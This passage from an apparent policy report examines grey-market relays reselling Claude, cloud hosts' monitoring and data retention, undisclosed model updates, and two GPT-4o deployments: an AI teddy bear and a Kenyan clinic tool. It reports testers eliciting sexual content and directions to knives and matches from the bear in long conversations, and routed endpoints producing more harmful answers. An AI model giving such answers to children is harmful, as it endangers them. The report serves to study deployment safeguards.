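Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many accounts broke the rules, and Anthropic may not know either. Assuming all 1.45 million bans were correct, the company caught half of the rule-breaking accounts if there were 2.9 million of them, and a tenth if there were 14.5 million.

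The total covers every kind of violation, from harmful requests to using Claude in an unsupported country. Anthropic does not break it down, so readers cannot tell how many of the accounts belonged to relays. One operator can also be counted thousands of times. If a relay replaces each account it loses, the number of bans keeps rising while its customers keep using Claude.

Banned users filed 52,000 appeals, equal to 3.6% of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. The small number of successful appeals is only limited evidence that few bans were mistaken, because someone who opened thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and a relay's customer has no account of their own to appeal for.

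A more useful report would separate bans by reason and include how long the accounts had been active and how often the same operator returned. Anthropic could also test its monitoring by running a few accounts that imitate misuse and counting how many it detects.

### What ordinary customers lose

The operator of a relay can read and keep everything that passes through it. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays stored data without adequate encryption, and that this data could leak or be sold (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*).

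In May, Qian found claims among Chinese programmers that relays sold their logs, but no proof that they did so systematically. Stronger evidence came in September, when, according to An Gwang-seop, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought records of users' conversations with Claude that a relay had stored, and used them for distillation. Dexter (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that a researcher had bought six terabytes of Claude data from a Chinese relay, including access keys for Xiaomi, Huawei and government bodies. A programmer who uses a relay for work can therefore also put an employer's systems at risk.

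Some people lost their privacy without choosing to use a relay. In its September report, as An Gwang-seop describes it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding questions from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. One user had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic could describe the footage because it had examined the traffic, so a second company that the user had not chosen also had access to it. China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies named in the report and then concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek.

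Customers also have no recourse when something goes wrong, because they have no contract with the developer and often don't know who runs the relay. They may lose their prepaid balance if the relay disappears. When the developer bans the relay's account, the warning goes to the operator rather than to its customers.

The US agencies advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the answers become less useful for training. If distillation traffic shares an account with ordinary customers, a student or programmer could receive a deliberately worse answer and have no way of knowing, whereas they would notice if the developer closed the account.

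### What attackers gain, and who pays for it

The same arrangement helps attackers, because a harmful request appears to come from the relay. Cimpanu reports that criminals use relays to disguise their location, hide activity on hacked accounts and run illegal services, such as apps that make fake nude images. In November 2026, CyberScoop wrote that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers used illicitly resold access to models. Others used cheap open models, which need no account with a developer, so closing every relay would not stop them.

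When access is stolen, the account holder can be left with the bill. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for usage they had not authorised. Another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. Two cases don't show how common account theft is, and Okta sells protection against it. It is also unclear how much of the access sold in China is stolen, as Team Cymru's researchers list theft only as a possible source.

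Stolen accounts are hard to detect because they belong to real customers who have passed every check and have normal histories. The developer has to notice a change in behaviour, such as a sudden jump in spending. A spending limit set by the customer would reduce the loss even if nobody noticed the change.

### Do identity checks and regional bans help?

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it says fraudsters exploited most often. These checks make opening thousands of accounts more expensive, and a reseller has to recover that cost from its customers.

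Qian argues that every new barrier has created a business that helps people get past it, and that the harm extends beyond AI. Some suppliers use the identities of real people, whom agents recruit in poorer countries. Someone could later use those people's faces or documents for financial fraud. The scale of this trade in AI accounts is uncertain, because the best-documented case Qian cites involves Worldcoin, an iris-scanning project, rather than Claude.

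The price of resold access is one test of whether the checks work, since it should rise if they make accounts scarce. In May, a month after the selfie checks began, Qian still found Claude on sale for about a tenth of the official price. However, the checks covered only some users, and a month may be too short to see an effect.

The LessWrong post argues that the grey market is the natural result of shutting China out, but exclusion seems to explain only part of it. Bans do push honest customers towards relays, since a researcher in Beijing who would gladly pay Anthropic cannot. Exclusion alone, however, would normally make resold access cost more than the official service, because buyers would have no alternative. Relays charge 70% to 90% less, so many customers would still have a reason to use them if Anthropic lifted its ban. Half of the 20 English-language resellers that Wu and colleagues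 tested also undercut the official price, which suggests that people outside China want cheap access too.

Lifting the ban would give honest customers a contract, a known model and a way to appeal. It would also help Anthropic see who was using Claude. But it would make access easier for the companies Anthropic accuses of copying its models, and the ban exists partly to prevent such copying. Nobody has measured how many relay customers would switch to an official service, or at what price.

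Stricter checks establish who opened an account, but not who is using it after the owner has shared, sold or lost it. To find that out, developers need to compare behaviour across accounts and companies. The US agencies recommend that developers, cloud hosts and resale platforms share such information, and Team Cymru has given the relay addresses it found to the affected AI companies. The Atlantic Council advises governments to make policy for the whole market, including resellers and subsidiaries, because lists of named companies and countries quickly go out of date.

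China's security ministry advises programmers to use authorised platforms. No authorised platform offers Claude or ChatGPT in mainland China, so programmers who follow this advice have to switch to a model that its developer offers there or run an open-weight model themselves.

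## Authorised hosts: who monitors, and which version is served

An authorised cloud host has the developer's permission, a known owner and a reason to stop misuse, so its customers should be better protected than those of a relay. The largest hosts monitor for misuse, but how closely depends on the model and the customer's contract. Their customers also struggle to find out whether they are using the system the developer tested.

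### What the hosts store and who can read it

The table compares Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. "Traffic" means both prompts and answers.

| Host and model | What is stored | Who may read it | Does the developer get it? | Who can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No | Everyone |
| Bedrock: OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems only | No | Eligible customers who ask |
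| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | No | Eligible customers, until 31 December 2026 |
| Azure: OpenAI models | Samples of suspicious traffic | Microsoft staff | No | Approved customers |
| Azure: Claude Fable | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic staff, if flagged | Yes | Eligible customers, for now |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Google is the developer | Customers with a master agreement |
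| Google Cloud: Claude Fable, GPT Astra | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged | Unclear | Projects the developer approves |

Anthropic has the strictest rules. Its *Covered Models* lists its most capable models, including Fable 5.2, and requires data to be stored for 30 days wherever customers use these models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as trying hundreds of slight variations of one request, is visible only across many messages.

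**Bedrock.** Customers must agree to this storage before they can use Fable. AWS's *Data retention* describes a scale of settings, from storing nothing to allowing review by AWS staff. Each model requires a minimum setting, and Bedrock rejects requests from customers who have chosen a lower one. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers had to allow sharing with Anthropic when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. AWS now reviews the content itself and does not pass it on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes an exception for all models, under which AWS may store suspected child sexual abuse images, review them and report them to the authorities.

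**Azure.** Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, and OpenAI cannot see the traffic. Microsoft first uses classifiers to flag harmful messages, then looks for patterns in the account, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Another model reviews a sample of what these checks flag, and a Microsoft employee steps in if that model is not confident enough. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, put the data storage limit at 30 days in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

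Anthropic, not Microsoft, runs Claude on Azure and processes the data. A company that moves its Fable app from Bedrock to Azure therefore also changes who can read its users' messages.

**Google Cloud.** Google Cloud keeps only suspicious Gemini prompts, for up to 90 days, while Google's Gemini API keeps traffic for 55 days. For Fable 5, Google Cloud requires customers to share their data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data where Google stores it. A customer with confidentiality duties should ask for a written answer on whether the data leaves Google's cloud.

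### Who can opt out

Large customers can often avoid storage or human review. By default, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most Gemini models. In August, it also offered an opt-out form to customers on its standard online terms, but its November documentation no longer includes one. Microsoft lets customers who meet extra eligibility criteria apply for an exemption.

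A small deployer on standard terms may therefore be monitored more closely than a bank. That can help a company with no reviewers of its own, but only if someone there responds when the host finds a problem. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, which would cut off all the customer's users.

Customers have good reasons to object to storage. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, and a law firm may have no right to let Microsoft read its clients' documents. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said a large Dutch bank would not allow Claude through Azure because of how the service handles data. Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 over the same 30-day rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*.

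More privacy can mean weaker monitoring. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately when a customer has opted out of human review. Anthropic is introducing a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with the option to store data in cloud space the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable in their own internal applications without having their data stored, though Anthropic's real-time filters still check their messages.

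### Filters also differ between hosts

Azure filters prompts and answers by default. OpenAI's own API does not have the same default filtering, according to *Silent Updates*, a study of 16 model developers and hosts (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). The same GPT-5 model could therefore answer a request through OpenAI's API that Azure would block.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* describes Bedrock's content safeguards as configurable, and AWS presents extra input checks as something customers can add. A small team that moves an app from Azure to Bedrock could therefore lose a filter without realising it had one. Google's abuse monitoring flags suspicious traffic for investigation, which may come after the user has read the answer, so it can't replace a filter.

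### From the safety test to the system in use

Developers publish safety results for a named model, but users get a whole system, including the host's filters, hidden instructions and settings. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, asks whether public documentation connects the two. It calls this connection a chain of custody, a term borrowed from the handling of evidence. The chain has three parts:

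- The safety evaluation identifies the exact version tested.
- The API shows customers which version is answering.
- The provider explains which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit what the old one covers.

The audit covered seven developers and six hosts, and none met all three conditions in its public documentation.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for the same connection between safety evaluations and served models at nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the developers published numerical safety results. Five documented how to select a fixed version, but only Anthropic named the fixed version it had tested, and some of its results came from other internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to trace an API answer back to the evaluation of the system that produced it.

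OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't state which dated version produced the results.

Customers who choose an alias, a name that the developer can point to a newer model, know even less about which version they are using. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall call a change in behaviour a **silent update** unless the provider discloses it and ties it to a version and a date. Only two of the nine developers flagged safety-related changes in their release notes.

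One person scored the providers, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study used public information, so a low score doesn't mean a company failed to test its updates. Better disclosure is possible, though. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, and customers can still request older versions by their codes.

### One name, different behaviour

The ICML paper also includes four small tests of deployed systems:

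- **Type of response.** Some systems steered users towards something safer without refusing. A test that counts only refusals would miss this protection.
- **Endpoint.** DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model that many companies host, behaved differently depending on which endpoint answered.
- **Language.** Behaviour within a single deployment varied with the language used.
- **Time.** The researchers repeated a test over 30 days with random variation in the answers switched off, and found that behaviour could change.

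These tests show that behaviour can vary but don't measure how often it does. They also can't identify the cause, because public documentation doesn't link any of the systems to a specific evaluated version.

A test published in August 2026 compared answers served under the name Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different hosts. The researcher sent the same 100 AdvBench requests through both routes at about the same time and collected one answer per request from each. Eleven language models graded the answers, and by their median score, 57% of the answers through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% through Google.

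Nearly all the disagreements involved moderately severe requests, such as those about fraud and hacking. Both routes refused most requests about the most serious dangers, such as weapons. Turning off Google's adjustable filters barely changed its result, so those filters do not explain the gap. When the researcher ran both halves of the test through OpenRouter, the gap disappeared.

The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests, so ordinary users would probably see lower rates on both routes. The author describes the result as proof that such a gap can exist, not an estimate of how common it is. The test covered one model name and one routing service and could not rule out that OpenRouter had changed the requests before passing them on.

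Selecting a dated version did not keep behaviour fixed either. Over twelve days, the share of requests that the dated version explicitly agreed to fell from 57% to 19%, though each day's figure again came from one answer per request.

#### Is the router serving the right model?

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, tested whether hosts on OpenRouter serve the open-weight models they advertise. The method uses one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Parikh first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then estimated how likely each model was to give the answers that came from an endpoint:

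P(answer) = (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

Here n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is how often Parikh asked it the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. In an invented example with N = 8 and V = 20, a model that gave the answer "petrichor" six times gets 6.1/10, or 61%, and one that never gave it gets 0.1/10, or 1%. The software combines these probabilities over all the questions and picks the most likely model. With forty answers, it picked the right model 92.5% of the time.

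Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. Another matched once Parikh allowed for reasoning being switched off, and the other two mismatches remained unexplained. Wrong models were much rarer than in the audit of unauthorised resellers, although the two audits used different models and tests.

The right model can still behave differently from host to host. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before almost every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints, but never at three others. Parikh also found 19 endpoints that charged for more input text than other hosts of the same model, given the same message. The extra text could be hidden instructions or a different way of formatting the message. Hidden instructions could affect safety, as the system prompt did in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1.

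### Why hosts change systems quickly

If a new jailbreak is spreading, users are safer when the host updates its filter the same day than when it waits for a full evaluation. Announcing the details could also help attackers get around the fix. But the host could still record afterwards when it changed the filter, without explaining how the new one works.

Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would allow this. A company that changed a component such as a filter or system prompt would have to disclose it within a set period. A measurable shift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and only a large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because of the cost and extra scrutiny. Someone would have to decide how large a change must be to require a new evaluation, and companies could tune their systems to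 pass whatever test the rules used.

### What a small deployer can learn from a published evaluation

Suppose a two-person company picks a model for its homework app because the system card reports that the model handles 99% of harmful requests safely. That figure can help the company choose between models tested the same way, but it does not show how safely the app will behave with the company's own instructions, its host's filters and its users' language.

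The company can reduce the uncertainty by choosing a fixed version, where its host offers one, and recording the host, version, filter settings and system prompt. It also needs to check its host's retirement dates, which can differ from the developer's. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Bedrock planned to keep it for another 143 days.

A short test of the finished app would catch the worst problems. If the harmful-response rate rose from 12% to 57%, the difference between the two Gemini routes, 20 requests would produce about 11 harmful answers instead of about two. A rise from 1% to 3% would be much harder to see, because even 100 requests would produce only about three harmful answers instead of one. The company should repeat a test before acting on a small difference. In the Gemini experiment, 36 of the 100 outcomes through OpenRouter changed between two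 runs, although the overall rate of explicit agreement stayed at 57%.

Small deployers could share this work by publishing their results, but contracts may discourage them. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied either restrict benchmarking or have broader bans on competing uses that could cover it. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. Such protection would let a university or charity test the same model on several hosts and publish results that small companies could use.

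## Two small deployers of GPT-4o: a toy maker and a Kenyan clinic network

A model's published safety results leave out much that depends on the company building the finished product. FoloToy, a toy company in Singapore, and Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, both built products on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda reported that clinicians made fewer errors with the model's help. Four months later, OpenAI cut off FoloToy after a consumer group got the company's teddy bear to talk about sex. Since both products used the same model, its refusals alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

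### How testers examined the Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 plush bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. A child holds down a button in the bear's paw to speak, and it answers aloud. Kumma used GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a website. FoloToy gave no age range for the toy.

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the US consumer group PIRG bought Kumma and three other AI toys. One of the others could not stay online, so PIRG tested Kumma, the Miko 3 robot and Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's model. Adult researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first early in a conversation and then in sessions of ten minutes to an hour. PIRG published sample answers without counts, so the results show what the toys could do but not how often they did it.

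In short conversations about mature topics, all three toys usually changed the subject or referred the user to an adult, though Kumma tended to give some information first. Kumma also told the testers where in a home to look for knives, pills and matches. Miko 3 told them where to look for matches, even with the user's age set to five.

Long conversations went much worse. Once a tester raised a sexual topic, Kumma discussed it in growing detail and added explicit topics the tester had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, and Anthropic reported a related weakness in Fable 5.1 a year later.

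Kumma was running on Mistral Large, not GPT-4o, when it explained step by step how to light a match, according to Murray and colleagues. *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, attributes those instructions to GPT-4o. The mix-up matters because OpenAI has no control over Mistral Large's answers.

The behavior of the other toys suggests that the deployer's choices made a difference. Curio's toy Grok kept to its limits in long conversations, though it may also use an OpenAI model, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. Miko 3 treated most messages as the start of a new conversation, so there was little chance for gradual escalation. But the testers pushed Kumma further than the others because it had been more willing to discuss romance, and they could not establish exactly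 which models the other two toys used.

### Who stopped it

PIRG published its report on 13 November. In a statement the next day, it said that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and its other AI toys and began an internal safety audit.

GPT-4o's refusals were the first safeguard. They led the bear to deflect some questions in short conversations, but they failed in longer ones. No filter blocked the answers that PIRG published. OpenAI told PIRG that it gives companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether toy makers had to use those tools. Whether or not OpenAI's monitoring had flagged FoloToy's account, OpenAI had not suspended it before an outside tester exposed the problem. OpenAI then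 acted under its usage policy within about a day.

Monitoring may have missed the problem because an explicit conversation can be acceptable in an app for adults. To recognise a violation, OpenAI had to know that the product was a toy. The system prompt may have shown this, but a filter that checked only the messages would not have had that information. A few bad conversations are also easy to miss among thousands of bedtime stories.

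### What the suspension changed

FoloToy soon put Kumma back on sale after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", Landymore reported in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught*. The company said it had strengthened the bear's protections for children.

It was less clear which model the bear now used. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* reported that Kumma would run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI had confirmed that OpenAI had restored access, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. A parent who bought the bear that week could not be sure whose model their child would be talking to, or whose usage policy applied.

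A suspension therefore puts pressure on a deployer but doesn't necessarily take the product off the market. Kumma already worked with several models, so FoloToy could replace OpenAI without redesigning the toy. Even after a permanent ban, it could still have used Mistral.

When PIRG tested the bear again in December, the toy no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to the article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Those topics had made the news, however, and a company can block particular topics without fixing the way safeguards weaken over the course of an hour. The article also reported that OpenAI was investigating a second toy maker, Alilo.

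OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet toy makers use them in products for much younger children. PIRG asked why OpenAI allows this, but its report includes no answer from the company.

Age labels may hide the conflict. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for families, found that some AI toys are labeled 13+ but show children aged three to eight in their advertising. Such a label could formally satisfy a developer's age rule. The problem is not limited to one bear, since the group's tests also found that AI toys sometimes gave unsafe or age-inappropriate answers, as CapRadio reported in *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

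### How Penda's AI Consult works

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most of the care at Penda's clinics. Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024 as a button they could press for advice. In January 2025, it released a second version that runs in the background of the medical record:

1. The officer fills in a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on.
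2. The software sends the record to GPT-4o without the patient's identity. The system prompt summarises clinical guidelines, describes Penda's clinics and gives examples of how to grade problems.
3. GPT-4o returns a green, yellow or red rating, with a reason and a suggested action.
4. A red rating opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge. A yellow one is optional reading. The officer makes every decision.

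The patient never talks to the model. Each request covers one record and ends with one answer, so there is no hour-long conversation in which safeguards could weaken.

The officers appear to have written in English, since their notes used English abbreviations such as "FGC" for "fair general condition". The results therefore don't show how well the tool would work in Swahili.

### Fewer errors, especially after coaching

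*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of the second version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the officers in each clinic access to the tool; in total, 57 had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had used AI. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among officers with the tool.

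| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The study also gives the number of visits needed to avoid one error, N, which makes it possible to work out the error rate without the tool:

error rate without the tool = 1 / (N × relative reduction)

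For diagnosis after coaching began, N is 18.1, so the error rate without AI Consult was 1 / (18.1 × 0.160), or about 35%. With it, the rate was about 29%. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and about 49% with it.

Physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green. Some of these may have been differences of opinion, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

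#### What the coaching involved

In the first month, officers with the tool often left red warnings unresolved. The software also ran silently for officers without access and recorded the warnings they would have received, so Penda could compare the two groups. Both groups ended 35–40% of visits with a red rating still in place.

Penda then asked respected colleagues in each clinic to coach the others. It told each officer how often their visits ended in red and how they compared with their peers. It also encouraged officers to write their notes during the visit, while they could still act on a warning. The share of visits that ended in red fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

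Coaching probably helped, but the study cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. During the first month, Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its warnings, and officers were still getting used to it. The reduction in testing errors was slightly smaller after coaching began.

#### Better care or better notes?

The physicians judged care from the written record, and officers with the tool wrote more. By the end of the study, their typical note was about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better, particularly history-taking, where the improvement was largest.

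Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call eight days after their visit. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What later studies found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of patient outcomes at Penda. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event.

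Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the result, perhaps because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other.

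The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helps patients recover, but it could have missed a small benefit because the team designed it to detect a halving of failures. Independent reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

As in the earlier study, officers with AI wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to approve of their diagnoses and treatment plans. The trial could have understated the benefit, because the researchers added no incentives to use the tool and officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the first version, which all the clinics had used in 2024.

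#### Harmful advice in the first version

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers still pressed a button to request advice. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and rated it a major concern in 37. Officers adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 visits. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

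Penda's own staff had earlier checked 99 of the tool's answers and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% of those answers had been harmful by the later reviewers' standards, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. The staff probably applied a more lenient standard or checked easier cases. A small deployer that audits its own product could miss harmful answers in the same way.

By the review's count, officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. In most of the major cases, the model had missed or endorsed an error already in the officer's notes, so an officer who changed nothing could count as having followed harmful advice. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than officers being drawn to bad advice.

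The trial also shows that a human decision-maker is not a complete safeguard. The main problem was that officers did not act on good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% safe or mostly safe, but officers followed only 20% of the warnings in full and 57% in part. The experts judged 72% of the officers' responses unjustified.

### What Penda had that FoloToy lacked

| | FoloToy's Kumma | Penda's AI Consult |
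|---|---|---|
| User | A child | A trained clinical officer |
| Task | Open conversation | Checking one medical record |
| Who decides what to do with an answer | The child | The officer |
| Records of use | None that parents could see | Inputs and answers, open to clinical managers |
| Testing before release | Unknown | By clinical and IT staff |
| Who found the problems | A consumer group | Penda's staff and outside physicians |
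| OpenAI's role | Supplied the model, then suspended access | Supplied the model, funded and co-wrote the 2025 study |

Penda's clinicians and IT team tried to break AI Consult before its release, and the clinicians set the threshold for a red warning. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), the most important safeguard in the first version's prompts was information about the local setting.

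**Records** let Penda investigate when something went wrong. An infant with low oxygen died during the first month of the 2025 study. The records showed that the model had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen, while the software was not displaying warnings reliably. Without the records, Penda might have blamed the model for missing the danger, when the display may have been at fault. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring a child's use, but PIRG's testers found no usage information in it. Curio gave parents full transcripts.

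OpenAI helped mainly with the research. Korom and colleagues credit the tool itself to Penda and the supplier of its records system. OpenAI paid for the 2025 study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and contributed to the analysis and writing, so it had an interest in the favourable result. The later trial had authors from Penda but none from OpenAI.

### How far the comparison goes

PIRG looked for the worst a toy would do, while the Penda studies measured typical results across thousands of visits. Nobody knows how often Kumma gave harmful answers to real children, and there is no published test in which someone deliberately tried to make AI Consult fail.

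Penda is also unusually well equipped for a small deployer. It has more than 100 clinicians and had used electronic records since 2017 and automated clinical reminders since 2019. The safety review calls it "reasonably well-resourced". A rural clinic with one clinical officer and an unreliable internet connection could not copy the whole arrangement.

A toy maker cannot have a trained adult check every answer before the child hears it. But it could limit how much of a conversation the model remembers, as Miko 3 does, or give parents transcripts, as Curio does. It could also offer only models it has tested in hour-long conversations. These measures are plausible, but PIRG's small comparison of toys does not show how well each measure works on its own.

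In the trial, GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits. Staff time could cost far more. In the 2025 study, the typical visit took 3.4 minutes longer with AI Consult, which would add about 23,000 hours a year across all visits. In the trial, however, the typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups, so the true figure may be much lower. Neither estimate includes the work of the people who wrote the prompts, coached the officers and read the records.

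A new deployer can copy Penda's silent mode more easily than Penda's staffing. A clinic could run a tool in the background for a few weeks, have a clinician check a sample of its answers, and start showing answers to staff only if the sampled answers are sound. A toy maker could have adults pose as children in long conversations before any child uses the product. OpenAI could ask for the results of such tests before it lets a company build a children's product on its models, but its November 2026 rule on prior approval does not cover children's products.

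## Incident reporting and legal duties along the supply chain

A consumer group exposed failures in Kumma, and Penda's staff and outside physicians found failures in AI Consult. Most small deployers have nobody to look for failures, so whether anyone learns of a harm may depend on who has a legal duty to report it. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, but each law covers only certain companies and kinds of harm.

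### An overdose in Berlin

Suppose a small company in Berlin downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to answer health questions in Hausa. Training the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ computing operations. A local clinic offers the chatbot to its Hausa-speaking patients. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, the chatbot recommends far too much, and the child is hospitalised with liver damage.

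The parent knows the child is ill but may assume they misread the dose. The hospital treats the overdose and might never hear about the chatbot. Nobody at the clinic reads Hausa, so its staff would learn of the chatbot's answer only from the parent or the hospital. The company could find the conversation if it kept logs and someone told it where to look. The original developer doesn't see the conversation because the model runs on the company's server.

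*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, describes this as a general problem in which each company can usually see only the components it manages. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and the passing remark ends up as a formal report. An investigator would need records from several companies to find out what went wrong. In the Berlin case, the wrong dose could have come from the original model, the fine-tuning data or the system prompt.

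The table shows what each party would have to do under the EU's AI Act. The last column assumes that the chatbot counts as a stand-alone high-risk system, a category explained below.

| Party | Would it notice? | Duty in December 2026 | Duty from December 2027, if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Sees the harm but may not suspect the chatbot | None | None |
| Clinic | Only if the parent or hospital mentions the chatbot | None | Tell the company and the national authority immediately |
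| Chatbot company | Only if someone complains | None | Report to the national authority within 15 days |
| Original developer | Almost certainly not | None for a model of this size | None for a model of this size |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The Berlin company is therefore the provider of the chatbot, the clinic is its deployer, and the original developer is the provider of the underlying model.

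When a deployer of a high-risk system identifies a serious incident, the Act requires it to immediately tell the provider, and then the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. The provider must report to the authority in the EU country where the harm occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious harm to a person's health counts as a serious incident, so the child's liver damage would qualify.

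These duties do not yet apply to the clinic and the company. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

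The European Commission's guidance on reporting serious AI incidents is also late. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page recent enough to include the Omnibus dates.

#### Is a health chatbot high-risk?

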